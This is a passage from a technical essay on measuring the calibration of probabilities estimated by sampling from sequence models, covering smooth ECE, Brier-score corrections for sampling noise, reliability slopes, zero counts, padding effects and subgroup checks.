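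*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) avoids this jump by measuring, roughly, how far the predictions would have to move on average to become perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is 0.001, because moving every prediction to 0.5 is enough. The paper shows that the smooth calibration error described earlier equals a version of this distance up to constant factors.

Smooth ECE is a practical relative of that measure. Instead of sorting predictions into bins, it averages the difference between outcome and prediction over nearby predictions, giving closer ones more weight. Nakkiran and colleagues used it with a fixed width of $\sigma=0.05$ to measure semantic calibration. If $d$ is the distance from calibration, then

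$$d-\sigma\;\le\;\text{smooth ECE}\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac1\sigma\Big)d.$$

If the smooth ECE is 0.03, some calibrated set of predictions is at most 0.08 away from the model's on average. The upper bound is loose because $1+1/\sigma$ is 21.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that two measures share the name "smooth ECE". One requires the user to choose a smoothing width and is slow on large datasets, while the other is fast and can set the width automatically. Neither measures discrimination. Chidambaram and Ge found that smooth ECE plots made it hard to compare two recalibration methods that differed in how much information their predictions kept. They recommend showing this amount next to the calibration curve.

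### Checking only the most likely class

Yang and colleagues' ECE measures calibration only for the most likely class, so it can be low even when the predicted risk of death is badly wrong, as in the earlier example of patients who were three times as likely to die as the model predicted.

Per-class ECE compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for each class, then averages the differences over all classes. It can expose an error in a single class, but a rare class contributes very little to the average. If players take an action 1% of the time and the model always gives it zero probability, the ECE for that action is only 0.01. When one class matters most, such as a player's death, a reliability diagram for that class is more useful than an averaged ECE.

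### Base rates, rare events and a few bad errors

AUC compares events with non-events, so it doesn't depend on how common the event is. Suppose we recalibrate the late checkpoint from the earlier example so that it correctly gives high-risk inputs a probability of 75%, then use it in a population where the event affects 1% of cases instead of 50%. If 75% of events and 25% of non-events still look high-risk, AUC stays at 0.75. But the model still gives high-risk inputs a probability of 75%, although only 2.9% of them now have the event.

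The Brier score has the opposite problem, since it depends so strongly on the base rate that rare events barely affect it. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that always forecasting the base rate $b$ gives a score of $b-b^2$. For an event that affects 1% of patients, this is 0.0099, while a forecast that calls the event impossible scores 0.0100. A much better model might correctly give 2% of patients a 25% risk and everyone else about 0.5%. Its score would be 0.0087, which looks like almost no improvement.

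Weather forecasters therefore often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of the base-rate forecast. The model that finds the high-risk patients has a skill of 12%. When outcomes are random, even perfect probabilities give a skill below 100%, because the Brier score can't reach zero.

Cross-entropy is very sensitive to rare events, but a few confident errors can dominate it. Suppose 995 of 1,000 cases have an average loss of 0.10, and in the other five the model gave the actual outcome a probability of one in ten million. Each of those five has a loss of 16.1, which raises the overall average to 0.18. They add at most 0.005 to the Brier score. We can't tell from the average cross-entropy alone whether a model is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in five cases, so we should also look at the largest individual losses.

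### What sampling adds to the Brier score

All of this assumes that we know the model's probabilities exactly. With Monte Carlo estimates we know only the share $\hat p$ of $M$ sampled sequences in which the event occurs. If the model's exact probability is $p$, we can write the error as

$$\hat p-y=(\hat p-p)+(p-y).$$

The first part is sampling noise. It averages zero whatever the outcome $y$ turns out to be, so the cross term disappears when we square the error and average over repeated sampling:

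$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p-y)^2\big]=(p-y)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{M}.$$

With 100 samples, the extra term is at most 0.25/100 = 0.0025 for one class and 0.0067 summed over three classes, which is small compared with FaceMed's Brier score of 0.35. With ten samples it could be ten times as large, so the same model would get a worse score just because it was sampled less. Ferro's *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts* splits the expected score in the same way, into the score with unlimited samples and an extra term.

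We don't know $p$, but we can estimate the extra term from the samples. On average, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ equals $p(1-p)(M-1)/M$, which is slightly too small. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects for this, and the corrected score is

$$(\hat p-y)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{M-1}.$$

Three of the ten invented histories in the table near the start ended in death. If the person did die, the ordinary Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49 and the corrected score is 0.49 − 0.21/9 = 0.467. The corrected score equals the share of all pairs of different samples in which both are wrong, here 42 out of 90.

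Ferro calls the ordinary score "unfair" for sampled forecasts and the adjusted one "fair", because only the adjusted one rewards samples that behave as if they came from the same distribution as the outcome. For a true probability of $q$, the model that minimises the expected ordinary score has

$$p=\frac{q-\frac{1}{2M}}{1-\frac1M}$$

when this lies between 0 and 1. If the true probability is 75%, the best model gives 75.3% with 100 samples, 77.8% with ten, and 100% with two. An overconfident model does better because its samples agree more often, which reduces the noise.

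*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (Roberts, 2026) describes the same bias in a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The correction works only if the samples are independent given the input. Roberts studied methods that adjust each forecast in a set using the others, and found that minimising the corrected score could then make the forecasts too spread out. Sequences sampled separately from one model are independent in this sense, but three diagnoses listed in a single response are not, because each depends on the ones before it.

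Whether to use the correction depends on what we want to know. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which studies a similar correction for a logarithmic score, advises against it when users will receive probabilities based on the same number of samples as in the evaluation, since those probabilities will contain the same kind of sampling noise. *GenCast* (2023) accordingly scores its weather forecasts without a correction. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses corrected scores to compare sets of different sizes. To find out whether longer training improved a model, we would normally use the corrected score.

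### Noise can look like overconfidence

Sampling noise also distorts reliability diagrams. The cases with the highest estimates include some with truly high probabilities and some in which the event happened to turn up in unusually many samples, so the event occurs less often in this group than estimated. For the same reason, it occurs more often than estimated among the cases with the lowest estimates. The points form a line flatter than the diagonal, as they would for an overconfident model.

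Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, worked out how much flatter. For forecasts that are perfect apart from sampling noise, the slope of a straight line fitted to all the cases is

$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb E[p(1-p)]/M},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the true probabilities vary between cases. They confirmed the formula on 200,000 simulated forecasts with known distributions.

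In the example with risks of 25% and 75%, the slope is 0.97 with 100 samples and 0.77 with ten. If the two risks are 45% and 55%, the slope is 0.50 even with 100 samples. Someone expecting a slope of 1 would conclude that this perfect model was badly overconfident. Its ECE would be about 0.02, even with unlimited test cases.

This matters when we compare different parts of a sequence. Two entries can be equally well calibrated, but the one whose true probabilities vary less from case to case will have the flatter line. Spaeth and Roberts showed this with simulated forecasts for three equally likely ranges of values. All the forecasts were perfect apart from sampling noise, but the middle range looked less reliable when the mean varied from case to case, and the outer ranges looked less reliable when the spread varied.

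We can estimate the expected slope without outcomes as $1 - \operatorname{mean}\left[\hat p(1-\hat p)/(M-1)\right] / \operatorname{Var}(\hat p)$, where the mean and variance are taken over the estimates $\hat p$. We should compare the observed slope with this value instead of with 1.

Finite sampling also narrows prediction intervals, but only slightly. If we sort 100 sampled times and remove the five lowest and five highest, the remaining interval contains the true time in about 88% of cases, ignoring ties, even when the model is perfect. Yang and colleagues' intervals contained it in as few as 23% of cases, so sampling explains very little of their overconfidence.

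### Conditional probabilities and zero counts

A conditional probability can be estimated from far fewer samples than were drawn. If a condition holds in only ten of 100 sampled sequences, the estimate uses only those ten, and its standard error can reach $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, or about 0.16. Sampling can then add as much as 0.025 to the Brier score, ten times the maximum for a marginal probability estimated from all 100. The number of matching samples differs between cases, so the correction has to use each case's own number.

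The test data shrink in the same way. If a condition holds for 1% of FaceMed's 2,329 test histories, only about 23 remain, which is too few for a useful ECE. Yang and colleagues' experiment used common conditions, which kept both problems small.

Rare events cause a different problem. An event with a probability of 1% is missing from all 100 samples with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the event then happens, the loss is infinite because it includes the logarithm of zero. *SEEDS* (2023), a paper on generating sets of weather forecasts, adds $10^{-7}$ inside the logarithm to keep the loss finite. The size of the loss then depends on an arbitrary constant, since each missed event has a loss of 16.1 with $10^{-7}$ and 6.9 with $10^{-3}$.

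For an event with a true probability of 1%, the exact forecast has an expected cross-entropy of 0.056. Estimating the probability from 100 perfect samples and adding $10^{-7}$ raises this to about 0.096. It is better to add half a count to each of the two outcomes, so that an event seen $k$ times in $M$ samples gets a probability of $(k+\tfrac12)/(M+1)$ instead of $k/M$. An event that never appears in the 100 samples then gets a probability of 0.5%, and the expected loss is about 0.059. This method works less well for events far rarer than one in $M$, because it overestimates their probability.

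### Most of an average can be padding

Sequence-level metrics average over entries, and in the games most entries are padding. Padding makes up about 90% of an average sequence in Seaquest and 82% to 87% in the other four games.

Seaquest's average ECE of 0.0435 could come from an ECE of 0.0435 at every entry, or from 0.30 over the first 20 entries and 0.015 over the other 180. The true pattern lies somewhere between, since Yang and colleagues found the largest errors early in the sequence. Padding the sequences to 400 entries would roughly halve the average without improving any prediction, because "end" is easy to predict by then. Games also differ in how much padding they have, which makes their ECEs harder to compare.

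Macro AUC has a related problem because it gives every action's AUC equal weight, even though only a handful of players may still be taking some actions late in a sequence. If nobody takes an action at a given entry, its AUC there is undefined.

Leaving out games that have ended to fix this introduces a new error. Suppose 70% of games have ended by entry 20 and the model correctly gives "end" a probability of 70% for every game. If we keep only the games still running, "end" never happens in the test data, and the model appears to be off by 70 percentage points. To avoid this, we would have to count only the sampled sequences that are also still running at entry 20. It is simpler to plot each metric by entry, or to weight each entry by the share of test games still running.

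### Subgroups and new populations

A model can be calibrated overall but not within subgroups. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk, and the event happens to 20% of the younger half and 40% of the older half. The overall ECE is zero, even though the predicted risk is 10 percentage points too high for the younger half and 10 points too low for the older half.

AUC can be similarly misleading. When tested on people of all ages, a model that can only tell young faces from old ones may have a high AUC for predicting death within 20 years. Among people aged 70 to 75, where doctors might need help, it could do no better than chance.

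Noise makes small subgroups look worse when ECE is calculated for each one. With 15 bins and predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.07 in a group of 300 and 0.02 in a group of 3,000. Comparing each group's average prediction with its observed frequency takes much less data. In the example with 500 patients in each half, the standard error of the frequency is about 2 percentage points, so the 10-point gaps are easy to detect. This comparison would miss errors that cancel within a group.

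Test data that resemble the training data also can't show how well a model will do elsewhere. The late checkpoint kept its AUC in a population where its probabilities were far too high. When only the base rate has changed, we can correct the probabilities by adding the change in the event's log odds to each logit. If the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, we subtract $\ln 99$, about 4.6, which turns a prediction of 75% into the correct 2.9%. If the relation between the inputs and the event has changed too, for example because a new treatment works better for some patients, this correction isn't enough.

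Long forecasts make the problem harder to avoid. We can test a 50-year health forecast only on people whose records began at least 50 years ago, and their medical care was different from what today's patients will receive.

### What to report

A paper that evaluates sampled sequence probabilities should report:

- The error against the true probabilities whenever the data are simulated, because ECE can halve while this error hardly changes.
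- The type and number of bins and the number of test cases, along with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.
- A reliability diagram for the outcome that matters most, which may never be the most likely class.
- The Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the base rate, because a score for a rare event looks good whatever the model does, and whether scores are sums or averages over classes.
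- The largest individual losses, because a few of them can dominate the cross-entropy, and how zero counts were handled.
- The number of samples, the number that met each condition, and whether the scores and the expected reliability slope allow for sampling noise.
- Every metric by position in the sequence, with the share of sequences still running, so that padding can't hide early errors.
- Average predictions and observed frequencies for important subgroups, with the number of cases in each, and results from a different place or period if the model will be used there.
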